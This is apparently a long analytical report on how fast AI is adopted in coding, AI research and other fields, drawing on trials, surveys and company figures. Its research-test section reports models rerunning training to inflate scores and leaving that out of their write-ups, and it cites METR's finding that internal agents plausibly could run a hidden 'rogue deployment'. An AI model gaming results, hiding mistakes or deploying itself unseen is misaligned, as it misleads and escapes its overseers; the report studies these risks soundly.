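Early trials of Copilot found large productivity gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) had 95 freelance programmers write a simple web server. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Everyone started from scratch with the same clear instructions, so the task was more like a contest problem than normal work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, combined workplace trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and less experienced developers gained the most.

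METR's trial in early 2025 found the opposite for experts. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. Based on the formula above, the slowdown may have occurred because people who know a codebase well can write a fix quickly themselves, and they reject more drafts because they know what the project expects.

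#### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed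 none of the tasks that METR had assigned to the no-AI group. Tasks had also become difficult to time because developers worked on other things while an agent ran.

All this probably hid some of the benefit of AI. The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had withheld important or daunting tasks from the trial, as well as large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more.

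*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large effect, but still estimates a speedup of only about 20%. This is the most useful later estimate from experimental data, but it applies to the tools of late 2025.

Programmers report far larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset.

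Even the lower figures are probably too high. The median respondent put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR measured a slowdown among the open-source developers it studied in that period. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

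### How far coding agents have spread

Developers have adopted coding agents despite uncertainty about the gains. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 90% of professional developers used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, but it surveyed more than 15,000 developers and weighted the results to reduce the influence of its own customers. In April, *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programming website Stack Overflow, found that 37% of all respondents and 40% of developers used agents daily at work. The figure for all respondents had been 14% in 2025. Both surveys imply that daily use became common in about a year.

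Estimates of how much code AI writes depend heavily on what is counted. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that in the *State of Web Dev AI* survey of 7,258 web developers, the average share of code respondents attributed to AI doubled from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. People who like AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it, as beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* acknowledges, so the doubling is more credible than either percentage.

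GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where most open-source projects and many companies keep their code, can directly count the pull requests that agents draft. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, by GitHub's figures, agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

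Outsiders can see less agent activity than GitHub can. Amplifying (2026) checked the 1,990 most recent public pull requests around 1 December and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8%. The difference between this and GitHub's figure is far too large to be sampling error. Many agents leave no public mark, and GitHub may also be counting private projects, where companies do much of their work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for traces of agents in whole projects instead and found them in 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects by late February.

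#### Revenue

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, increased its revenue from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave these figures in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. They seem to be year-end *run rates*, meaning current income scaled up to a full year, since they match the run rates in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

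Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is a ninefold rise in ten months. Amodei had guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year, and it did in the second half. From April to October the run rate rose from $30 billion to $81 billion, a pace of about sevenfold a year.

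ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's actual revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter and that the company still made a net loss. Not all of this revenue comes from coding. In February 2026, Claude Code had a run rate of just over $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's total. Other firms also pay to use Anthropic's models in their coding tools, so coding's true share is larger, but the company's total revenue is only a rough indicator of how much programming AI does.

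### Amodei's scale

Amodei complained to Patel that people had misunderstood his forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. They thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He set out a scale to show how far apart those two things are:

| Step | Where things stand in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of lines of code | Reached at Anthropic and some of its customers, but web developers reported an average of 56% |
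| AI writes 100% of lines | Not reached across the industry |
| AI does 90% of engineers' tasks, including testing, setting up computers and writing memos | Not reached across the industry |
| AI does 100% of the tasks that engineers do today | Not reached |
| Demand for engineers falls by 90% | No sign of it |

The industry as a whole therefore seems to be below the first step, though some companies are well past it. The third step looks distant for most companies. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) found that 67% of developers who build with AI use it to write code in areas they know, and 61% use it to find faults. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

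The formula from radiology shows why the first step matters less than it sounds. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code. If AI did all of that instantly, the engineer would work 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as fast. If AI instead did 90% of *everything* the engineer does, the engineer would work 1 / 0.1 = 10 times as fast. Even then, demand for engineers would fall by 90% only if customers wanted no more software than before, and it would not fall at all if they wanted ten times as much.

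### Has there been a flood of new software?

Patel was unimpressed by counts of lines of code. Compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions, have long written all the code that computers run, and nobody takes that as a measure of productivity. He asked where the "renaissance of software" was. People said they were starting many projects with Claude Code, but he saw no wave of new features and products that wouldn't otherwise exist. The programmer Mike Judge had made a similar argument in September 2025 in *Where's the Shovelware?*. His charts of new mobile apps, video games and web domains showed no jump.

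The amount of code being produced has risen sharply since then. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) counts 27.7 million public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in a week of September 2025 and 57.8 million in a week of March 2026, so the rise had probably begun when Patel spoke. Only about 5% of the commits in the later week were visibly made by AI tools. GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2026) announced record numbers of commits in October, and Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports a sixfold increase in a year, to 7.4 billion a month.

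Pull requests are a somewhat better measure, because each one proposes a change that somebody presumably wants. GitHub's percentages imply about 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September. Agents account for more than half of that increase.

These numbers only partly answer Patel's objection. Code is an input, and the amount agents produce doesn't track how useful it is. Replit's coding agent, for instance, saves a commit after every prompt. Robbes and colleagues did find that many agent-assisted commits add features or fix bugs. But if the value of the software had risen close to sixfold, METR's respondents probably wouldn't have reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

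Counting new apps in the app stores has the same weakness, because an agent can now build a simple one for $25, as one did in the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues. Evidence that customers use and pay for much more software, or that existing products improve much faster, would settle the matter. The trials don't measure either, and the best estimate from them is still a gain of about a fifth.

### Junior programmers

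*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on whether AI has reduced employment among young programmers. In the American payroll records it analyses, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak by July 2025, while employment of older developers had held up much better. It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the decline.

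The timing casts doubt on the view that AI caused most of the fall, which began in late 2022, when Copilot could do little more than finish a line or a short function. Interest rates were also rising, and technology companies were laying off people they had hired during the pandemic. To account for these pressures, the economists compared young workers in jobs that AI can affect with young workers in other jobs at the same company, and still found a clear relative decline. This comparison rules out problems that affected everyone at a company equally, but companies short of money may have cut junior programmers first. The data stop before most of the growth in daily use of agents, so the effect could be larger by now.

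The early tools are unlikely to have hurt juniors by making them less useful, since less experienced developers gained the most in the Copilot trials. Agents may be different, because a senior engineer can now give them the small, well-defined fixes that used to go to a new graduate. The scarce skill becomes judging whether the result is good, which usually takes years to learn.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who work in an organisation of one rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year. Stack Overflow attributes the rise to agents that let one person do the work of a team, but some of these people may be working alone because they couldn't find a job.

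### Why coding agents spread so fast

The most important reason is probably that code is easy to check. A programmer can run an agent's code immediately to see whether it crashes, and good tests will catch many subtler faults. In Stack Overflow's survey, 48% of respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, while only 7% also trusted it for important work decisions. Easy checking also helped AI developers build the models, because they can train a model on millions of programming tasks and use the test results as feedback. Amodei was most confident about AI's progress on tasks that can be easily checked.

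Programmers can also undo a bad change in seconds if they catch it before release, because they keep every earlier version of their code. Once customers are using the software, a fault can delete their data or stop them from paying, and restoring the old code doesn't repair the damage. Programmers use AI much less for running live systems, even though they have the same models and employers and mostly face no legal barrier. The difference between 67% and 20% is therefore fairly good evidence that the consequences of mistakes affect adoption, although agents may also be worse at this work.

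Programmers were unusually well placed to adopt the tools. They build software for themselves, can install an agent in minutes, and, unlike hospital staff, don't need a purchasing department to connect it to other systems. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% by the middle of the year. Amodei said large companies were slower than start-ups because their legal and security departments had to approve the tools, but that the delay was only months.

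People don't need a licence to write most software, or a professional's signature to release it. The company that sells the product is responsible for its faults, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so companies could adopt coding agents without changing who was responsible.

### The four dates for coding

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark date | 2022 | AlphaCode does about as well as the median contestant on Codeforces |
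| Launch date | 2024 | Replit offers an agent that builds whole apps for people who can't read the code |
| Field date | Not established for the job as a whole | Maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches by models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Ten-percent date | By March 2026 for first drafts; unknown for unreviewed work | Agents start 17% of pull requests on GitHub |

The deployment lag is about four years if writing a first draft counts as doing the work. If only autonomous use counts, the lag is at least four years and may already have ended. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, so if people merged a quarter of those without reading them, AI would have passed 10% by that standard. Nobody seems to have measured how often people do this, and Stack Overflow found that people still monitored most agents used at work.

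AlphaCode is a lenient choice for the benchmark date, since slightly more than half of the contestants beat it. Starting from the 2025 ICPC finals would cut the lag to about a year or less. Either way, most of the delay was spent turning a system that could solve one-page puzzles into one that could navigate a large codebase. Once such agents existed, daily use rose from 14% to 37% in about a year.

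## AI research inside AI companies

An AI company can start using a new model on the day it works. This use matters more for takeoff speed than any other customer's, because if AI helps build better AI, the better AI can help more with the version after that. Capability takeoff can then speed up while hospitals and law firms are still negotiating over an older product. No company has yet reached the extreme case, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people.

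### How AI helps to build AI

AI companies improve their models in a repeating cycle. Researchers think of a change that might help, such as a new training method, and engineers write the code for it. They test the change on a small model and, if it works, include it in the long, expensive training run that produces the next large model. That model then helps with the next round. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has divided this work into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one.

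Within AI research, AI has got furthest in writing code. This matches what researchers expected in Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), which found that they thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The main delay for code is now human review, which became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude now also checks each change, and Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website.

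Limited computing power delays experiments and training. An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the company still needs enough chips to run them.

Ideas and evaluation still depend on human judgement. Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is far behind them at choosing goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

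### Use before release

Companies use their best models before anyone else can. Anthropic's staff were working with Claude Mythos Preview before the company released it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite OpenAI's statement that its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped to train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks. Some models stay internal permanently, or at least for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the graph also includes the unreleased models.

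Outsiders cause most of the delays in medicine and driving, but hardly any are involved when an AI company uses its own models for research. The developer is its own customer, so it doesn't have to persuade a buyer or wait for a purchasing department. It also bears the risk itself, and a bad change mostly means a failed training run. It can therefore give an AI access to live systems with little preparation, which a hospital would be unlikely to do. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two or three days.

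The developer largely approves its own use as well. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the company's risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

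Letting AI companies approve their own use of agents has dangers. For a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any person's knowledge. An outside regulator might have wanted to settle whether this was a risk before the companies put the agents to work.

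### How much faster is the research?

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI.

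These reports are weak evidence, because nobody can observe how fast they would have worked without the tools. METR's 2025 trial found that experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. Some impressive examples are hard to convert into a speed-up. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the four years can't be counted as time saved.

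The best outside evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

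The factor of two is quite uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument for the 80%.

If the factor is right, researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, methods must now contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5, so they are improving three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. If the two are equally important,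 a simple model is

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

If *C* is unchanged, tripling the rate takes 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 by now because the easy improvements are made first. She notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now estimate their speed-up at about 12 times.

That agreement is weak evidence, because the same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 3.2 times if the true acceleration is 1.4, and staff have overestimated such gains before.

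Other companies report less. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. In June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

### Tests of research ability

Anthropic asks each new model to do the same exercise of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, but AI has clearly overtaken people at this exercise.

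Models do much worse when they have to find the method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

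Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance improve their scores. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even when the method does nothing. Both models' transcripts include reasoning that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A researcher who hands a project to such a model has to check all the work, which uses up some of the time saved.

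Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, fell short of the human paper's result even though the paper was probably in their training data, so having the idea is only part of the difficulty.

Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended research. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors rejected both of the papers it wrote, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

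The agent's first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways.

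The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict. They had also spent months on questions that the agent had six days to answer, though more time might not have helped it much, because it left over half of its model budget unspent. The bigger weakness is that the two studies together cover only three research questions, and stronger models have come out since.

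Models' judgement shows some signs of improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest the next step instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But when the researcher's step had been good, models did better only about 20% of the time.

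### Why proofs are different

These failures look odd beside AI's results in mathematics that year. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, The Decoder reported. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, based on a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input. Even Fable 5, which made no progress on Epoch AI's research test, scored 88% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

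A lack of originality can't fully explain the failures in AI research. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson recounts that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a completely new construction.

A likelier explanation is that software can check a proof. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and makes 500 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

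1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99.3%

and a proof checker will pick out the good one at almost no cost. If a person had to read all 500 attempts to find it, the same AI would be nearly useless. Developers can also train the model on the checker's verdicts, as they do with software tests. No software can decide in the same way whether a research question is worth asking, or whether a dataset is good enough to support the conclusion. Trying out an answer can also take weeks of computing.

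Anthropic replies that AI research seldom needs great insight. It says most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that much of that work can be measured by a score. In its example, two researchers working on an AI safety problem closed 23% of the gap between a weak and a strong result in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

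The main question is how much of AI progress consists of work that a computer can score. If most of it does, AI could speed up research a great deal without ever acquiring good judgement. METR's finding doesn't settle this, because METR mainly measured progress on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train a model for.

### Missing ability, computing power and friction

Little of the remaining delay in automating AI research comes from friction. The companies want to automate the work and already let agents do whatever they can do well enough. People still choose the goals because models are worse at it, and check the results because models make mistakes and sometimes hide them. Some code review may soon be only a habit, though, because many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

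A shortage of computing power limits what a company gains from using AI, but it doesn't delay that use. A general AI would also have to wait for its experiments to finish. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

Companies or governments could still deliberately create delays. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the company says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. METR was then partway through its assessment, which found that Anthropic was progressing at about double the old pace.

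### The four dates for AI research

| Date | When | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark date | Between May 2025 and April 2026, for one narrow exercise | Claude overtakes skilled people at speeding up training code |
| Field date | September 2026 for well-defined tasks, by OpenAI's own measure; not reached for the whole job | OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" |
| Launch date | Does not apply | The developer is the customer |
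| Ten-percent date | Between February 2025 and May 2026 for code; not reached for open-ended research, as far as anyone has shown | Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rises from a few percent to over 80% |

The deployment lag for code is at most about a year, and Claude may have passed the ten-percent mark before it passed the benchmark. People still review much of that code, so this use is largely assistive. The lag for AI research as a whole can't be measured yet because no system has matched skilled researchers on an open-ended test.

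## The five lags compared

Machine translation accounted for more than a tenth of the world's translation volume before it could match a professional translator, while driverless cars still account for far less than a tenth of driving 19 years after their first standard test. In the table below, "so far" means that the period had not ended by December 2026, and "disputed" means that the date depends on a test that can be contested.

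| | Driving | Medical imaging | Translation | Coding | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark date | 2007 (disputed) | 2017 (disputed) | 2018 (disputed) | 2022 (disputed) | 2025–26, one narrow exercise |
| Field date | 2023 | Not reached for the whole job | 2025, ordinary texts | Not established | 2026, well-defined tasks |
| Launch date | 2020 | 2018, one eye disease | 1997 | 2024 | Does not apply |
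| Ten-percent date | Not reached | Not reached | 2012 at the latest, by words | By March 2026, first drafts | 2025–26, code |
| Benchmark to field | 16 years | 9 years so far | 7 years | 4 years so far | 5 to 16 months |
| Field to launch | Launch came 3 years earlier | Launch came first | Launch came 28 years earlier | Launch came first | Does not apply |
| Launch to ten percent | 6 years so far | 8 years so far | 15 years at most | 2 years at most | Does not apply |
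| Deployment lag | 19 years so far | 9 years so far | Negative, by words | About 4 years | A year at most, code |
| Main cause of delay | Rare situations, then building a fleet | Software that reads few kinds of scan | Errors of context; distrust with important texts | Large codebases | Weak research judgement |
| Present share | 0.006% of American miles | Almost no reports | Nearly all words; unknown for paid work | Over 40% of GitHub pull requests, as drafts | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, much of it reviewed |

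In all four cases that have a launch date, the launch came before the field date. The time from field date to launch was meant to measure how long a working system waited for permission, but for whole jobs there was no such wait. Companies launched early in a small part of the job, or where mistakes did little harm, and improved the product while people used it. Any delay from friction therefore falls mostly in the years after launch, when the product was still improving, so it is hard to separate from delay caused by missing ability.

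The choice of test can change a lag by more than a decade:

| Case | Longest defensible lag | Shortest defensible lag |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 19 years so far, from the Urban Challenge | 3 years so far, from the first good crash comparisons |
| Medical imaging | 10 years so far, from a 2016 paper on diabetic eye disease | Not yet begun, since no system has matched radiologists across the job |
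| Translation | 8 years so far, for paid work | Negative, by words |
| Coding | 4 years so far, for unreviewed code | Under a year, from the 2025 ICPC finals to first drafts |
| AI research | About a year, for code | Negative, if Claude wrote a tenth of the code before it passed the benchmark |

If we compare the longest lag in each row, driving has the longest and AI research the shortest. But the ranges overlap, and driving's shortest lag is below coding's longest. Using a strict test for one case and a lenient one for another could therefore produce almost any order.

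### What separates short lags from long ones

Six features of the work might explain the differences.

| | Driving | Medical imaging | Translation | Coding | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | Can be a death | Can be a death | Usually trivial | Small before release | Mostly wasted computing |
| How soon errors show | At once | Months or years | Often never | Seconds to months | Hours to never |
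| Can a person check cheaply? | No | No | Only by reading both languages | Often | Code yes, findings no |
| Who answers for errors | The fleet's owner | The doctor who signs | Usually nobody | The software's seller | The developer |
| New hardware needed | Millions of cars | Little | None | None | Chips for experiments |
| How much of the task AI covers | All of it, in mapped areas | Single findings | Most ordinary text | Most code, less of the other work | Code and well-defined experiments |

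The harm an error can do fits the lags best. Driving and imaging are the two cases where a single mistake can easily kill, and they are also the furthest from ten percent. The pattern also holds within translation, where people skip human review mainly for low-stakes texts. It fails for early mammography software, which spread quickly even though a missed cancer can be fatal. However, that software was used only as an aid.

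AI research is an exception that is harder to explain. AI companies use agents internally even though a rogue deployment could harm people far outside the company. Adoption probably depends on the potential harm to whoever decides on it, which can be much smaller than the potential harm to everyone else.

How soon errors show is, by itself, a poor predictor of the lag's length. Driving has the longest lag even though a crash is obvious immediately, while machine translation, whose mistakes readers may never discover, spread first. Finding a bug quickly helps programmers because they can undo the change, but nobody can undo a crash.

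Code is easy to check, which helps to explain the short lag in coding. The lag in imaging is longer, in part because the only way to check a report is to read the scan again. Ease of checking can't explain the short lag in free translation, because almost nobody checks the output. People can skip the check when an error does almost no harm.

Liability explains the lags less well than its reputation suggests. Waymo is liable for its whole fleet, yet it does far less than a tenth of driving. Liability fits American radiology better, since many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed. The factor would fit better if it were redefined as whether adoption moves liability to someone new, which happens in driving and radiology but not in coding or AI research. But this definition was easy to find once the lags were known, so its good fit is weak evidence.

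The need for hardware explains why driving will take years to reach ten percent even if the software is ready, but it doesn't explain the slow progress in imaging, where hospitals already own the scanners and computers. Narrow coverage of the task fits the slow progress in imaging, but coverage doesn't account for the pace in driving or coding. Waymo's cars do the whole job within their areas and have hardly spread, while coding agents spread quickly despite leaving engineers with much of their work.

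### How little five cases can establish

With only five cases, a factor can fit perfectly by luck. Suppose a factor has no effect on lags and applies to two of the five cases at random. There are ten possible pairs, so it has a one in ten chance of picking out driving and imaging. If someone tries six such factors, and they are independent, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 47%

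The real factors aren't independent either. Work where errors can kill also tends to be hard to check and to draw legal scrutiny, so we can't tell from these cases which factor causes the delay.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Radiology is famous largely because Hinton's forecast failed, and self-driving cars are famous partly for missed deadlines. A task that AI took over quickly would get less coverage. Suppose half of all tasks have long lags, and a long lag makes a task four times as likely to become a well-known example. Then 80% of the well-known examples will have long lags. Coding and AI research, by contrast, get attention because fast adoption there could speed up AI itself. A fair sample would start with every task on which AI matched experts in a given year and track deployment in all of them.

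Translation and coding disprove the claim that AI always takes decades to spread, and radiology disproves the claim that AI soon replaces the workers in a profession once it beats them on a test. But the five cases can't establish the average lag or the odds that the next one will be short.

### Weather forecasting as a check

The six factors above were drawn from other work, so weather forecasting is a useful check on them, though it isn't a random choice because the field is known for having moved fast. Forecasters have long relied on *numerical weather prediction*, in which supercomputers solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. The leading system belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a public body that serves 35 countries.

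ECMWF did not expect AI to replace that method soon. *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, 2023) reports that after several years of research, the centre had tentatively concluded that AI forecasts were unlikely to become operational and not worth much of its money. Then a run of papers, mostly from technology companies, changed that outlook within about a year. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, in November 2022, was the first model whose makers claimed it beat ECMWF's forecasts on most variables.

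Google DeepMind followed a month later with GraphCast. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. Feeding each prediction back in 40 times gives a ten-day forecast. The team trained the network on weather records from 1979 to 2017, tested it on later years, and compared it with ECMWF's best single forecast. The comparison covered 1,380 targets, made up of 69 quantities, such as temperature at a given height, at 20 points over the ten days. GraphCast had the smaller average error on 90% of the targets, and on 99.7% when the team left out the two highest levels. Most of the targets where it did worse were in the stratosphere.

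Such scores can flatter an AI model, because training it to minimise squared error rewards vagueness. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second will hit one of two towns, each equally likely, and leave the other calm. A forecast that names one town is perfect half the time and wrong about both towns the other half, so its average squared error is

½ × 0 + ½ × (40² + 40²) = 1,600

A forecast of 20 metres per second in both towns always scores 20² + 20² = 800, which halves the error but predicts something that will certainly not happen. Lam and colleagues tested for this by blurring each system's forecasts by the amount that most improved its score, and GraphCast still did better on 88% of the targets.

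ECMWF checked the claims itself by running the new models live on its own daily data from early 2023. It was the first centre to do so, and it made the charts public. Chantry and colleagues found that the headline scores held up, including against direct observations, though Pangu-Weather predicted winds that were too weak in Cyclone Freddy. ECMWF started a project to build its own model in summer 2023 and had a first version running in real time by October, according to its *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*. The model became operational on 25 February 2025, 26 months after the GraphCast paper. The American weather agency, NOAA, put a model based on GraphCast into operation in December 2025, according to its *Change Log*.

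#### Why a cautious public body moved fast

ECMWF could test the models thoroughly without endangering anyone. A forecast has no effect on the weather, so a model can forecast an old year and researchers can score it against what happened. With two forecasts a day, one year gives about 730 tests of each target. Recorded drives are much less useful for testing a car, because a car that brakes differently changes what everyone around it does next. Live forecasts are also easy to score, since the outcome is known within days.

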